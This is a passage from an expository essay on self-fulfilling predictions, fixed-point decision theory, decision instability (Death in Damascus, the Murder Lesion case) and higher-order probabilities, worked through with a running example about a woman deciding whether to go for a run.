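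Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In a model with many hermits, the old result holds, and a correct public forecast is possible if a correct private one is. If everybody is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a private one isn't. Someone who has no idea whether depositors will panic can still announce a bank run and be right, because depositors who believe the announcement will withdraw their money. Maya is in a similar position when believing she will act makes her more likely to act.

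Others doubted that the conditions hold in real societies. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that even otherwise well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecast uses a very narrow class of data. In *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, Øfsti and Østerberg (1982) objected that Simon's real assumptions were about society and that no theorem could establish them. That seems right, since Brouwer's theorem applies if people's reactions form a continuous function, and only a study of people can show whether they do.

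The cosmologist John Barrow objected more bluntly in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem can't be applied to discrete things like choices. On any one morning, Maya either runs or doesn't. If her credence and her circumstances completely settle which, then f can only be 0 or 1. A continuous function that takes only those two values never changes, so continuity would rule out any effect of her credence. But if f is a frequency over many mornings, with different weather and different amounts of sleep, it can take values in between and change gradually. The theorem therefore applies to Maya's habits over a series of mornings. It doesn't guarantee a correct prediction about tomorrow if everything else about tomorrow is already fixed.

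### Sealed and announced predictions

Someone's actions are easier to predict if they don't learn the prediction before acting. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) imagines that Alice can predict what Bob will do. If she tells him, he can falsify her prediction by doing something else, which makes it an unusual kind of knowledge. She can prevent this by sealing the prediction in an envelope for him to open after he acts, or by sending it to him in code and withholding the key.

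People can defy a prediction about themselves if they are told it first, which some find reassuring, but Aaronson doesn't make much of this. He thinks that if the predictions in Alice's envelopes were reliably right, Bob's view of himself would probably change as much as if she had told him in advance. Limits on self-prediction also don't stop Alice from predicting Bob, since she needs only a little more computing power than he has. Aaronson once wrote a simple program that guessed whether a person would next press G or H, using only the patterns in their earlier presses. It was right about 70% of the time, though anyone could have reduced its score to zero if it had displayed each guess first.

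The response function explains the difference. Suppose the contrary Maya has a credence of 0.3 that she will run. Her neighbour knows this, so he can be certain that she will run, and he will be right as long as he keeps it to himself. If he tells her and she believes him, her credence rises to 1 and she stays in bed. His prediction was sound given her original credence, but announcing it changed that credence. So someone with no fixed point can still be perfectly predictable to everyone else, even though she can't stop her own credence from affecting what she does.

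### Does the case for probability still hold?

Garrabrant concludes more generally from cases like these that the usual reasons for using Bayesian probability don't apply when an agent's beliefs change the facts. He divides facts into those the agent has observed, those the agent affects, and those with no influence in either direction. A standard argument for having credences that obey the probability rules is that anyone who breaks the rules could switch to credences that are more accurate however things turn out. He objects that this argument assumes the facts stay the same whatever the agent believes.

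The contrary Maya illustrates the objection. Suppose her credence is 0.45 that she will run and 0.05 that she won't, which breaks the rules of probability because the two don't add up to 1. A common way to measure inaccuracy is to square the distance of each credence from the truth (1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't) and add the results, so a lower score is better. She scores 0.55² + 0.05² = 0.305 if she runs and 1.105 if she doesn't. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would score 0.18 and 0.98, which is better in both cases, so by the standard argument she should switch. But with 0.45 she runs and scores 0.305, while with 0.7 she stays in bed and scores 0.98. No pair of credences that obeys the rules can bring her score below 0.5.

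Readers raised several objections to Garrabrant's argument. One critic said he had drawn his boundaries badly, since people are often uncertain about the past, as when a coin has landed under someone's hand. Garrabrant conceded that he couldn't cleanly separate the known past from the unknown. The same critic said that most of the future doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, such as when the Sun will engulf the Earth. That limits the scope of the argument, but it still holds for Maya's run.

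A better objection is that there are other arguments for the probability rules. Cox's theorem derives them by extending ordinary logic to uncertain statements, without reference to accuracy or time. The Dutch book argument also seems to hold, since the loss is the same whether or not Maya runs, but it relies on bets on her own act, and such bets have difficulties.

The critic also suggested that a Bayesian could include the agent in the model. Maya would then treat her own credence as one of the facts that affect whether she runs. This is reasonable, but it leads back to f(p) = p, and the probability rules don't ensure that the equation has a solution or pick one if it has several. So Garrabrant seems right that something is missing, although this gives Maya little reason to let her credences in running and not running add up to anything but 1.

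### Choosing the best fixed point

*FixDT* (Demski, 2023) builds a decision theory on this equation. Garrabrant coined the name, which is short for fixed-point decision theory. The agent begins with a view about what would happen given each set of probabilities it might adopt, whereas an ordinary Bayesian begins with a set of probabilities. This view amounts to a believed response function. The agent must then adopt a fixed point of that function, and if there are several, it should choose the one with the highest expected utility.

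Suppose running is worth 5 to Maya and staying in bed is worth 1. If her confidence reinforces itself, her fixed points of 0, 1/2 and 1 have expected utilities of 1, 3 and 5, so she should be certain that she will run. If f(p) = p for every p, she may pick any credence and should again pick 1. Picking a credence this way looks very much like deciding to run, and Demski at first hoped to do without a separate concept of action. For example, a robot's motor could turn on whenever the robot was confident enough that the motor would turn on.

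The theory doesn't allow wishful thinking. Suppose that f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p for Maya. She would like to be certain that she will run, but a credence of 1 would be wrong on 30% of mornings, so she has to accept the fixed point, 0.4. The rule also applies to Marušić's smoker. Suppose that one in nine smokers like her would quit even if certain of failure, and that being certain of success would double this to two in nine. Then f(p) = 1/9 + p/9, and the only fixed point is 1/8. Confidence does help her, but it raises the credence she can defend only from 0.111 to 0.125.

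Demski says that f will be easiest for a frequentist to accept, since a frequentist can read it as a calibration curve. Normally, a forecaster who says 90% and finds that only 80% of the predicted events happen should say 80% in future. But if the frequency was 80% because the forecast was 90%, saying 80% might lower the frequency to 70% or raise it to 100%. The forecaster needs a point on the curve where the frequency equals the forecast, and adjusting the forecast towards the observed frequency may not lead there. This reading requires a series of comparable trials, so Maya again has to judge which mornings are comparable.

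Demski's main worry is about learning f. An agent sees what happened, but never sees its probability. Suppose Maya's true function is 3p² − 2p³, and she gives it half her confidence. She gives the other half to a more pessimistic hypothesis, p/2, under which she runs half as often as she expects to. The average of the two functions has only one fixed point, at 0, so she becomes certain that she won't run, and she never does. Both hypotheses predicted this, so her confidence in each stays the same, and she never learns that if she had been certain she would run, she would have run.

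Attracting fixed points seem easier to learn than repelling ones. With the true function and a credence of 0.9, Maya runs on about 97% of mornings, so the evidence favours hypotheses that raise her credence towards 1. Near a repelling point, the evidence moves her credence away from the point. At 0.51 she runs on 51.5% of mornings, which favours a credence further from 1/2, even though 1/2 would also have been accurate had she held it. Demski offers this as a reason for pessimism, not as a proof that repelling points are unlearnable. Maya might still infer that one exists without settling on it, if her credence varied for unrelated reasons and she recorded it every night. She would see that she runs less often than she expects at 0.4 and more often at 0.6, and guess that her credence matches her frequency of running somewhere in between. But the gaps are only about five percentage points,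 so she would need about 400 mornings at each credence before either gap was twice the standard error.

One commenter on *FixDT* asked what was so bad about choosing only among attracting points. This restriction is often harmless. In the example, it rules out 1/2, which Maya didn't want anyway. But it can also rule out the best fixed point. If f(p) = p², both 0 and 1 are fixed points, and 1 repels. Maya would be correct if she were certain that she will run, but if she starts with a credence of 0.95, repeatedly correcting it lowers it to 0.90, 0.81, 0.66 and eventually close to 0.

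Demski imagines a news network in this kind of trouble. It reports how many bank runs to expect, and when several forecasts would each come true, it honestly picks the one with the fewest runs. But each week brings about 5% more runs than it forecast, so it keeps raising its numbers, and the runs increase. Its executives suggest cutting every forecast by 10%. Demski objects that the results would no longer be probabilities, and that viewers who noticed could add the 10% back. Maya would notice at once if she tried this on herself. (An honest number may not even earn her the best score for accuracy, as *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* argues.)

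### Whether such beliefs are special

One reader took Garrabrant's argument further, claiming that external reality underdetermines beliefs like "I will go to the beach this evening" because their truth depends on the person who believes them. Achmiz (2025), in *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?*, replies that these beliefs aren't special, since people's actions are part of reality too. "I will go to the beach" is true if the speaker goes and false otherwise, just as "it will rain" is true if it rains. Similarly, someone from the tropics flying to Murmansk may not know whether snow is white until they land. In each case the person lacks information and can use a probability until they find out.

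Achmiz thinks this seems circular because people assume that the belief comes before the decision. Normally a person decides to go to the beach and therefore believes that they will. The belief can also turn out false if a tsunami closes the beach, or if the person catches a cold or doesn't feel like going when evening comes.

Achmiz is right that, even if f(p) = p, Maya's belief that she will run is true only if she runs. He is also right that most beliefs about one's own acts follow decisions. But this doesn't address the case where Maya decides to run, feels sure that she will, and so sets no alarm. Her belief came from a decision and still affects what happens. In a later comment, Achmiz called the idea of a world that reacts to beliefs "confused in an important way", but put off explaining why.

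Evidence can leave open which credence Maya should adopt, depending on f. If f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, anyone who knows the function can work out that the answer is 0.4. Maya has a choice only if f has several fixed points, and Achmiz's tsunami shows how easily that choice disappears. Suppose she would run exactly as often as she believed, except that illness or bad weather stops one run in twenty. Then f(p) = 0.95p, and 0 is the only credence that remains correct when she holds it.

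## When the best choice depends on what you expect to choose

So far, Maya's credence has affected how likely she is to run, but not whether running is a good idea. In other cases, what she expects to do affects which option is best. Suppose she will run tomorrow, either in the park or by the canal, and wants to be alone. Her neighbour wants to join her and will wait wherever he predicts she will go. If she expects to choose the park, she should expect to meet him there, so the canal looks better. But once she expects to choose the canal, the park looks better.

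*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) presented the best-known problem of this kind, Death in Damascus. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, as Death had expected. In Gibbard and Harper's version, quoted in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019), the man knows that Death works from an appointment book based on highly reliable predictions made weeks ago. He also knows that he will die if and only if the book lists the city he is in. Whichever city he expects to choose, he has reason to think the other one is safer.

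### Two ways to value an option

Suppose running alone is worth 10 to Maya, meeting her neighbour is worth 0, and he predicts her correctly 80% of the time, whichever route she takes. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the act. If she chooses the park, he is by the canal with probability 0.2, so the park is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. The canal is also worth 2, and neither value depends on how likely she is to choose either route.

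Causal decision theory instead uses her unconditional credences about things her act can't affect, such as where he is waiting. Let p be her act credence that she will choose the park. Her credence that he is in the park is then 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. The park is worth 8 − 6p and the canal is worth 2 + 6p. At p = 0.7, the park is worth 3.8 and the canal 6.2. At p = 0.3, these values are reversed.

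Spohn thought that act credences play no role in choosing, but here Maya's act credence affects which route she should prefer. He could reply that she needs only her credence about where her neighbour is. But that credence determines her act credence, as her credence about the million did in Newcomb's problem.

An option is ratifiable if it still looks best when the agent supposes that she chooses it. If Maya supposes that she chooses the park, she should be 80% confident that her neighbour is there, which makes the park worth 2 and the canal 8. So the park is not ratifiable, and neither is the canal. In Newcomb's problem, however, taking both boxes is ratifiable for a causal decision theorist, because it adds $1,000 whatever the predictor did.

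### Deliberating in small steps

The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled what an agent might do when the ranking of her options keeps changing. Harper (1993) explains the model in *Dynamic Deliberation*. The agent starts with a credence in each option, calculates each option's expected utility and compares it with the "status quo", which is the average of those utilities weighted by her credences in the options. She then raises her credence only in options that beat the status quo, and raises her total credence in those options. Her new credences in the options give her evidence about the world, so she updates her other credences, recalculates the utilities and repeats the process until nothing changes.

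She makes small changes because each calculation is only an estimate of how the options will look when she has finished thinking. If she instead became certain of whichever option looked best, Maya would switch between the park and the canal forever. (The strong form of the crowding-out thesis would deny her the act credences she starts with.)

The philosopher Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case, which he proposed in 2007 as a counterexample to causal decision theory, illustrates the model. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, refraining is worth 0, and missing is worth −10 because he would take revenge. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them more likely to shoot and certain to miss.

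Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, supposes that 30% of people in Mary's position have the lesion. Of those who have it, 70% shoot. Of those who don't have it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Mary's initial credence that she will shoot is therefore 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28. Her credence that she has the lesion is 0.21/0.28 = 0.75 given that she shoots, and 0.09/0.72 = 0.125 given that she refrains.

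If P(L) is her credence that she has the lesion, shooting is worth 10 − 20P(L). At first P(L) is 0.30, so shooting is worth 4 and looks better than refraining. But if she supposes that she will shoot, P(L) rises to 0.75 and shooting is worth −5. If she supposes that she will refrain, P(L) falls to 0.125 and shooting would be worth 7.5. Neither option is ratifiable, because each looks worse than the other once she supposes that she will choose it.

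One rule that Joyce mentions for Skyrms's model multiplies the credence in each option by its utility divided by that of the status quo. The utilities have to be positive, so we can add 10 to both. Shooting then starts at 14 and refraining at 10, and the status quo is worth 0.28 × 14 + 0.72 × 10 = 11.12. Mary's credence that she will shoot rises to 0.28 × 14/11.12, or about 0.35. If the conditional probabilities of 0.75 and 0.125 stay fixed, her deliberation continues like this (with the added 10 removed):

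| Step | Credence in shooting | P(L) | Value of shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.28 | 0.30 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| Resting point | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.0 |

At 0.6, shooting and refraining are equally good, so she has no reason to change her credence that she will shoot. Above 0.6, refraining looks better and that credence falls. If we had added 100 to the utilities instead of 10, she would have taken smaller steps towards the same resting point. Harper reports Skyrms's more general result that a resting point for one rule of this kind is a resting point for all of them, provided beliefs about the world are updated in the same way.

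### Which probabilities stay fixed

Mary can't keep all her original opinions during this process. When she reaches 0.6, she still thinks that 75% of shooters have the lesion. But her credences now imply that someone with the lesion has a 0.9 chance of shooting and someone without it a 0.3 chance, compared with 0.7 and 0.1 in the statistics.

Joyce calls this free updating. In constrained updating, Mary keeps her conditional probabilities of shooting, 0.7 with the lesion and 0.1 without it, and lets the other conditional probabilities change. The options are still equally good when P(L) is 0.5, but her credence that she will shoot is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4. Joyce prefers constrained updating here because he thinks Mary should see her act as partly an effect of the lesion, but he admits he has no principled argument against free updating.

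The choice matters a lot to anyone who wants a probability from Mary. Egan thought it was clearly irrational for her to shoot. Joyce denies this, but he takes the 0.4 to show that a rational Mary leans towards refraining. With free updating, she would lean towards shooting on the same facts.

Neither 40% nor 60% is a good forecast if everyone in Mary's position reasons as she does. Each of them would end up with a credence of 0.5 in having the lesion, although Joyce stipulates that exactly 30% of them have it. If his statistics are right, 28% of them shoot. Mary may have special reasons to think she is more likely than average to have the lesion, but that can't be true of everyone in her position.

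Some evidential decision theorists would change the conditional probabilities in another way. Ellery Eells argued that whatever disposes a rational person to an act must work through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows those beliefs and desires, the act gives her no further evidence. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box would then no longer be evidence that the million is there, so evidential decision theory would also favour taking both.

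Skyrms found that an evidential deliberator could get stuck before reaching that conclusion, while still almost sure that she would take one box. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that she should keep deliberating as long as her act still seems to be evidence about the million. In Huttegger's model, her probabilities of the million given one box and given two boxes converge as she deliberates, and she ends up certain that she will take both.

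Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, applies this model to a traveller for whom surviving has a utility of 10 and moving to Aleppo has a utility of −1. Simple evidential decision theory favours staying, since Death will probably be in whichever city she chooses and staying avoids the loss from moving. For a causal deliberator, the options tie when her credence that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45. If Death's predictions are 99% reliable, her credence that she will flee is also about 0.45. (Khan gives 0.474, which seems to leave out the −1 for moving when Death is in Aleppo.) Khan found that the end point of Huttegger's process in this problem depends on exactly how the evidence fades, so the process doesn't reliably make the two theories agree.

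### What a credence of 0.6 means

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, treats a resting point like Mary's 0.6 as only a state of belief. He holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision, which seems to rule out both shooting and refraining. He therefore lets deliberation end in a "mixed decision", a set of credences about what one will do. If there are several resting points, he says, an ideally rational person is at the one with the highest expected utility. *FixDT* uses the same rule to choose among fixed points. Arntzenius concedes that his view is "odd, to say the least", because it evaluates a person's credences about her acts rather than the acts themselves.

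Another proposal is that Mary use a device that makes her shoot with probability 0.6. Arntzenius objects that people hardly ever have such a device, and that someone who had one would face a different problem, with an option for every possible setting. Joyce shows that the device wouldn't help Mary anyway. If its output is unrelated to the lesion, using it gives her no evidence about the lesion, so P(L) stays at 0.30. Shooting outright is then worth 4, while using the device is worth only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

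The man in Death in Damascus can do better by tossing a fair coin. If he decides to toss one, and thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, going straight to one of them is no better than tossing. But Armendt mentions a version in which Death hunts down anyone who randomises.

Joyce thinks an act credence changes its meaning during deliberation. It starts as a prediction, but at the resting point it measures the strength of Mary's motives. She can then believe that people with her motives shoot 40% of the time without having to believe that she has a 40% chance of shooting. This distinction is hard to maintain for someone who has to state a probability. If Mary knows how often people with her motives shoot, and knows nothing else that sets her apart from them, that frequency also seems the right credence for her to have about shooting.

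We can use the response function from the last section to find which credence would be accurate. With free updating, Mary shoots if her credence in shooting is below 0.6 and refrains if it is above. This is like the contrary Maya's response function, but with the jump at 0.6 instead of 0.5. Only 0.6 can be a fixed point, and whether it is one depends on how Mary breaks ties. If she shoots in 60% of ties, a credence of 0.6 is accurate, but if she always refrains in a tie, she has no fixed point.

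*Dicing with death*, a 2017 post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in effect assumes that Mary breaks ties at the right rate. When deliberation ends in indecision, something else has to break the tie, and Schwarz argues that this tie-breaker will look random to the agent, with probabilities that match her indecision. He quotes Harper's remark that she will have "reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". On this view, 0.6 is both Mary's credence and the frequency with which she would shoot over many such choices.

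But Skyrms's model doesn't require people to break ties this way. Maya, for example, might take the park whenever she can't decide. If she knows this, she can't stay at a credence of 0.5, because she should expect to choose the park. Then she should expect to meet her neighbour there, and the canal looks better again.

### Mixed strategies in games

Game theorists have a similar dispute. Suppose Maya's neighbour is also choosing where to go, and meeting her is worth 2 to him in the park and 1 by the canal. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. In the only equilibrium here, he chooses the park with probability 1/2 and Maya chooses it with probability 1/3. But if he is equally likely to be in either place, both routes are worth the same to Maya, so she has no reason to choose the park with probability exactly 1/3.

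The game theorist Robert Aumann answered that the 1/3 is her neighbour's credence that she will choose the park. With that credence, he values the park at 2 × 1/3 and the canal at 1 × 2/3, so he has no reason to prefer either. Neither player has to choose at random. Joyce wants to read Mary's resting point in much the same way, but he notes that Mary has no opponent. The credence can only be Mary's own, so it has to be accurate about an act that it also influences.

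Skyrms showed that, in his model, the resting points of the players' deliberation are exactly the Nash equilibria if all the players start with the same credences and know one another's rules for changing them. Harper objects that the starting credences can lead the players to the wrong equilibrium.

In one of Harper's examples, the first player can end the game and get 0.6, or choose left or right without the second player seeing which. Left gives the first player 1 if the second player also chooses left, and 0 if not. Right gives 0.2 if the second player also chooses right, and 0.8 if not. If both players start with equal credences in all the moves, left and right are each worth 0.5 to the first player, who therefore drifts towards ending the game.

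Harper thinks rational players would do better. If the first player chooses right, the second player's best reply is also right, which gives the first player only 0.2. A rational first player would therefore never choose right, so a second player who gets a turn should infer that the first player chose left, and choose left too. The first player can predict this, choose left and get 1.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

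In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues asked what programs would eventually do if they had to learn in situations like these. The programs estimate each action's reward from experience, and over time they increasingly choose whichever action has the highest estimate. The rewards depend on both the action and the program's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions. This would be the case if Death could read the program's code.

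Bell and colleagues proved that if such a program keeps trying every action and its policy settles, it settles on a ratifiable policy, meaning that no action is better than the ones the program takes, given that it follows that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the program takes both boxes and earns 5, although a program that always took one box would earn 10. A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards vary continuously with the policy, but the program may not be able to reach it.

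In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. One common type of program gives nearly all its probability to the action that currently looks best, so it can't settle on an even split. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions for a type of program that mixes its actions more smoothly. The problem's only ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time, but the program tends to move away from that policy when it gets close, and it almost surely never settles on a policy.

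The frequencies of a program's actions can settle even if its policy doesn't. In Death in Damascus, for example, a program could keep switching between almost always staying and almost always fleeing. It could then flee about half the time overall without ever giving fleeing a probability near one half.

Bell and colleagues proved two constraints on these long-run frequencies for programs that nearly always take the action that looks best. First, every action that keeps a positive share must earn the same reward when the program always takes that action. Second, if two or more actions keep a positive share, then for each such action A, some other action B must earn at least as much as A when the program mostly takes A and occasionally tries B. Otherwise the program could stay with A forever.

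Sometimes even the frequencies don't seem to settle. Bell and colleagues had a program play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose each move with the same probability as the program did. A win was worth 1 and a loss −10. In five runs, the program kept changing which move it played most and stayed with each one for longer and longer, so the frequency of "rock" in its record depended on when the count stopped. The researchers believe the frequencies would never settle, but they have only experimental evidence, not a proof.

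### Having to do one thing

Mary can have a credence of 0.6 that she will shoot, but she still has to shoot or refrain, and Arntzenius's theory doesn't address which she should do. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz objects that decision theory should connect people's beliefs and desires with their behaviour, not just with their beliefs about their behaviour. He wants it to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and instructions that specify only a credence of 0.6 are incomplete.

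Joyce answers that Mary may do either. At the resting point, both options have the same expected utility, so she can pick one, as people take one of two identical tins from a shelf. Armendt adds that she may not have to work out the resting point. If she can see that her deliberation would go back and forth and end in a tie, she can "just pick" straight away.

Armendt also denies that Mary has to reach the resting point, or act as though she had, to choose rationally. He thinks causal decision theory applies at every moment, using the credences she has then. She should shoot if she has to act while P(L) is 0.30, but refrain if she has to act after concluding that she probably has the lesion. He thinks Egan was wrong to use Mary's later beliefs to judge a recommendation based on her earlier ones.

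Joyce requires Mary to use all the freely available relevant evidence before she acts, including the evidence that shooting currently looks best to her. Armendt is right that thinking takes time and people sometimes have to act before they finish. But Mary needs only a few seconds to realize that her preference for shooting is a sign of the lesion. If she has those seconds, it is hard to see why she should act on the 0.30.

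Picking also brings back the regret that Arntzenius wanted to avoid. If Mary picks shooting and notices that she has, her credence in having the lesion rises to 0.75 and refraining looks better. She could have foreseen this, so a mixed decision protects her from regret only until she finds out what she is about to do. Joyce accepts that she will regret whatever she picks if the lesion influences how people break ties. He thinks this doesn't make her irrational, because she would regret any option. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, tentatively sides with Joyce and argues that in many cases Arntzenius's solution relies on an incorrect calculation of expected utility.

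Being undecided can also be worse than it is in Skyrms's model. At a credence of 0.5, each route is worth 5 to Maya by the causal calculation, so her indecision is also worth 5 in the model. But suppose her neighbour is right 80% of the time even about how she breaks ties. Then she has only a 20% chance of running alone, and her indecision is worth 2.

Schwarz makes this point with a case in which Death perfectly foresees how the man's indecision will end. If the man stays undecided, he is certain to die. He doesn't know which city Death is in, so going straight to either one seems to give him an even chance of surviving, which looks better than staying undecided. But once he decides on a city, the other looks better. He therefore has no ratifiable option and no stable state of indecision.

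In a comment on the post, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow replied that indecision should not count as an option. If it did, the theory would require the man to have a credence of 0 in choosing indecision and 1/2 in choosing each city. But a man with those credences is undecided, so the theory would both require indecision and forbid it. Schwarz agreed that indecision isn't an option, but said that the theory still has to take the drawbacks of indecision into account if it recommends it.

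He also describes a case in which Death always foresees the outcome of indecision but foresees a straight decision only 60% of the time. Schwarz finds it tempting to say that the man should simply decide on a city, even though neither choice is ratifiable. That advice seems right, because it gives him a 40% chance of surviving instead of none. Whichever city he chooses, he will then think that the other would have given him a 60% chance.

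If Maya's neighbour can predict how she breaks ties but not how a coin lands, she could toss a coin on her doorstep, which would raise her chance of running alone from 20% to 50%. *Dicing with death* discusses a similar case, proposed by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which tossing the coin costs a small fee. A causal decision theorist who is certain she will toss the coin will think it slightly better to go straight to the park, because she would have the same even chance of being alone and save the fee. So tossing the coin isn't ratifiable either. But it has the highest expected value of any state she could end up in, and that seems a good enough reason to toss it.

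## Beliefs about your own beliefs, and where the regress ends

To use her response function, Maya has to know what credence she will hold at bedtime. If she tries to work this out at supper, her conclusion about the run may change that credence, so she has to allow for that effect. Doing so gives her a new conclusion, which may change her credence again. To predict her act, she needs to know what she will believe about it, which depends on what she believes about that belief, and so on.

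Philosophers have long discussed another regress, which arises even when beliefs don't affect the event they are about. If Maya says the probability of rain is 0.45 but isn't sure of it, she seems to need a probability that 0.45 is right, and then a probability for that probability. David Hume thought such a series would destroy the original belief.

### Probabilities people feel unsure of

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, explains why anyone would want a probability of a probability. Suppose someone gives each of the 32 possible results of five coin tosses a probability of 1/32, but also thinks that four or five heads are more likely than heads on the first two tosses. These opinions conflict, because six of the 32 results have at least four heads and eight begin with two heads. Most people would keep the first opinion because they feel surer of it. Savage admitted that he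 couldn't define "surer" within his theory. He saw the appeal of using second-order probabilities to explain it, but thought they met "insurmountable difficulties".

Max Woodbury raised one difficulty. Suppose Maya thinks it equally likely that the right probability of her running is 0.6 and that it is 0.8. She would use the average, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, in every bet and choice, so she is back to the single number she was trying to improve on. Savage added that she could also be unsure of her second-order probabilities, which would start an endless hierarchy. Even that hierarchy would have an overall average, the limit of the averages at each level, so Woodbury's objection would apply again.

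Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, argues that Maya has to use the average. If she had a credence of 0.75 in running while her second-order probabilities averaged 0.7, she would have two prices for the same ticket, and a clever bettor could buy at one and sell at the other. Kyburg concludes that second-order probabilities add nothing to an ordinary distribution over combined possibilities. In Maya's case there are four:

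| | She runs | She stays in bed |
|---|---|---|
| The right probability is 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The right probability is 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Adding the first column gives 0.7.

The table is easiest to understand if 0.6 and 0.8 are frequencies. Kyburg's example is a die that may be loaded. Each way of loading it gives six long-run frequencies, and the agent has a credence that the die is loaded in that way. Maya likewise had a credence in each of her possible rates of running when she used Laplace's rule. A credence about a frequency is an ordinary credence about a fact she doesn't know, like a credence in rain, so she needs no further probability to hold it.

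The average of 0.7 leaves out how unsure Maya is of her rate. If she were certain that her rate was 0.7, her credence in running on both of two given mornings would be 0.49, and a run on the first would not change her credence in running on the second. If she thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8, her credence in two runs is (0.36 + 0.64)/2 = 0.50, and a first run raises her credence in the second to 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71. Her response to new evidence can therefore reveal uncertainty about her rate that a single bet on tomorrow can't.

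In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, Pearl (2013) uses this idea, which he takes from de Finetti, to explain what it means to be unsure of a probability. (His paper and Kyburg's both date from the 1980s.) Suppose a coin made by a crooked gambler has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. The average is 0.5, the same as for an ordinary coin. People are less sure of this 0.5 because they can think of fairly likely facts about the coin that would change it.

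Pearl counts possible causes of the event and rival explanations of anything already observed. He leaves out the event's effects, even though learning of them would change the number, because knowing that they could be observed doesn't make anyone less sure beforehand. If a hidden bell will ring when the coin lands heads, hearing it would tell you the result, but knowing about the bell doesn't make you less sure of the 0.5. By this standard, Maya is unsure of her 0.7 if she hasn't seen the forecast for frost, but the chance that a neighbour will report seeing her in the park makes no difference. This seems a good answer to Savage's complaint that "surer" was vague, and it needs only ordinary probabilities.

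### Credences about a credence

Now suppose that 0.6 and 0.8 are credences. Maya is unsure how strongly she believes that she will run. Pearl compares a credence to a mental thermometer's reading of how certain a person is of a proposition. It is odd to point the thermometer at its own reading, but he answers that when Maya assesses her chances and arrives at 0.6, this is an event in her mind, and she can have a credence in it as in any other event. De Finetti held that statements of probability are neither true nor false, but he accepted that whether a person holds a particular opinion is a matter of fact. Skyrms relied on this concession when he defended higher-order probabilities in 1980.

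We still need a rule to connect a credence with credences about it. In 1966 the philosopher David Miller examined the obvious candidate: Maya's credence in running, given that the probability of her running is x, should be x. Miller thought this led to an absurd result. Let x be "my credence in not running". Her credence in running, given that it equals her credence in not running, should then be her credence in not running. But the two can be equal only if both are 1/2, so the rule also makes this conditional credence 1/2. Her credence in not running must therefore be 1/2, and the same argument would work for any other proposition.

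Skyrms found that Miller's argument mistakenly treats two different numbers as the same. If Maya's credence in not running is in fact 0.3, "my credence in not running" refers to 0.3, but on the supposition that her credences in running and not running are equal, the phrase refers to 0.5. The rule, which Skyrms named Miller's principle, is safe as long as x is a fixed number.

Even so, the averaging that works for frequencies can give an odd result here. Suppose Maya is certain that her present credence in running is either 0.6 or 0.8, and thinks these equally likely. By Miller's principle and the usual averaging, her credence in running is 0.7. But then she is mistaken in being certain that it is either 0.6 or 0.8. She can avoid this by giving some credence to 0.7 itself, for example 0.2, with 0.4 for each of 0.6 and 0.8.

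She can also avoid it if the two credences belong to different people or different times. Her credence at supper may be 0.7 because she thinks it will be 0.6 or 0.8 by bedtime. Gaifman (2016), in *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities*, gives a formal theory along these lines. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, reports that one of its axioms is Miller's principle with two separate probability functions. Gaifman allows the agent to suppose further facts about probabilities, but no other facts. Without this restriction, Maya could suppose both that her bedtime credence in running will be 0.6 and that she won't run. The axiom would then require a credence of 0.6 in running, when the right answer is 0. The unrestricted axiom could hold only if she knew everything by bedtime, with every credence at 0 or 1.

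Skyrms also used credences about credences to analyse a rule of Jeffrey's for updating beliefs. Suppose Maya glances into the dark garden and her credence in frost rises from 0.3 to 0.8, though she couldn't say what she saw. Her credence in running is 0.4 given frost and 0.9 given no frost. Under this rule, she should keep those two figures and weight them by her new credences in frost and no frost. Her credence in running then falls from 0.75 to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5. Skyrms showed that this counts as ordinary learning from evidence if she learns "my credence in frost is now 0.8".

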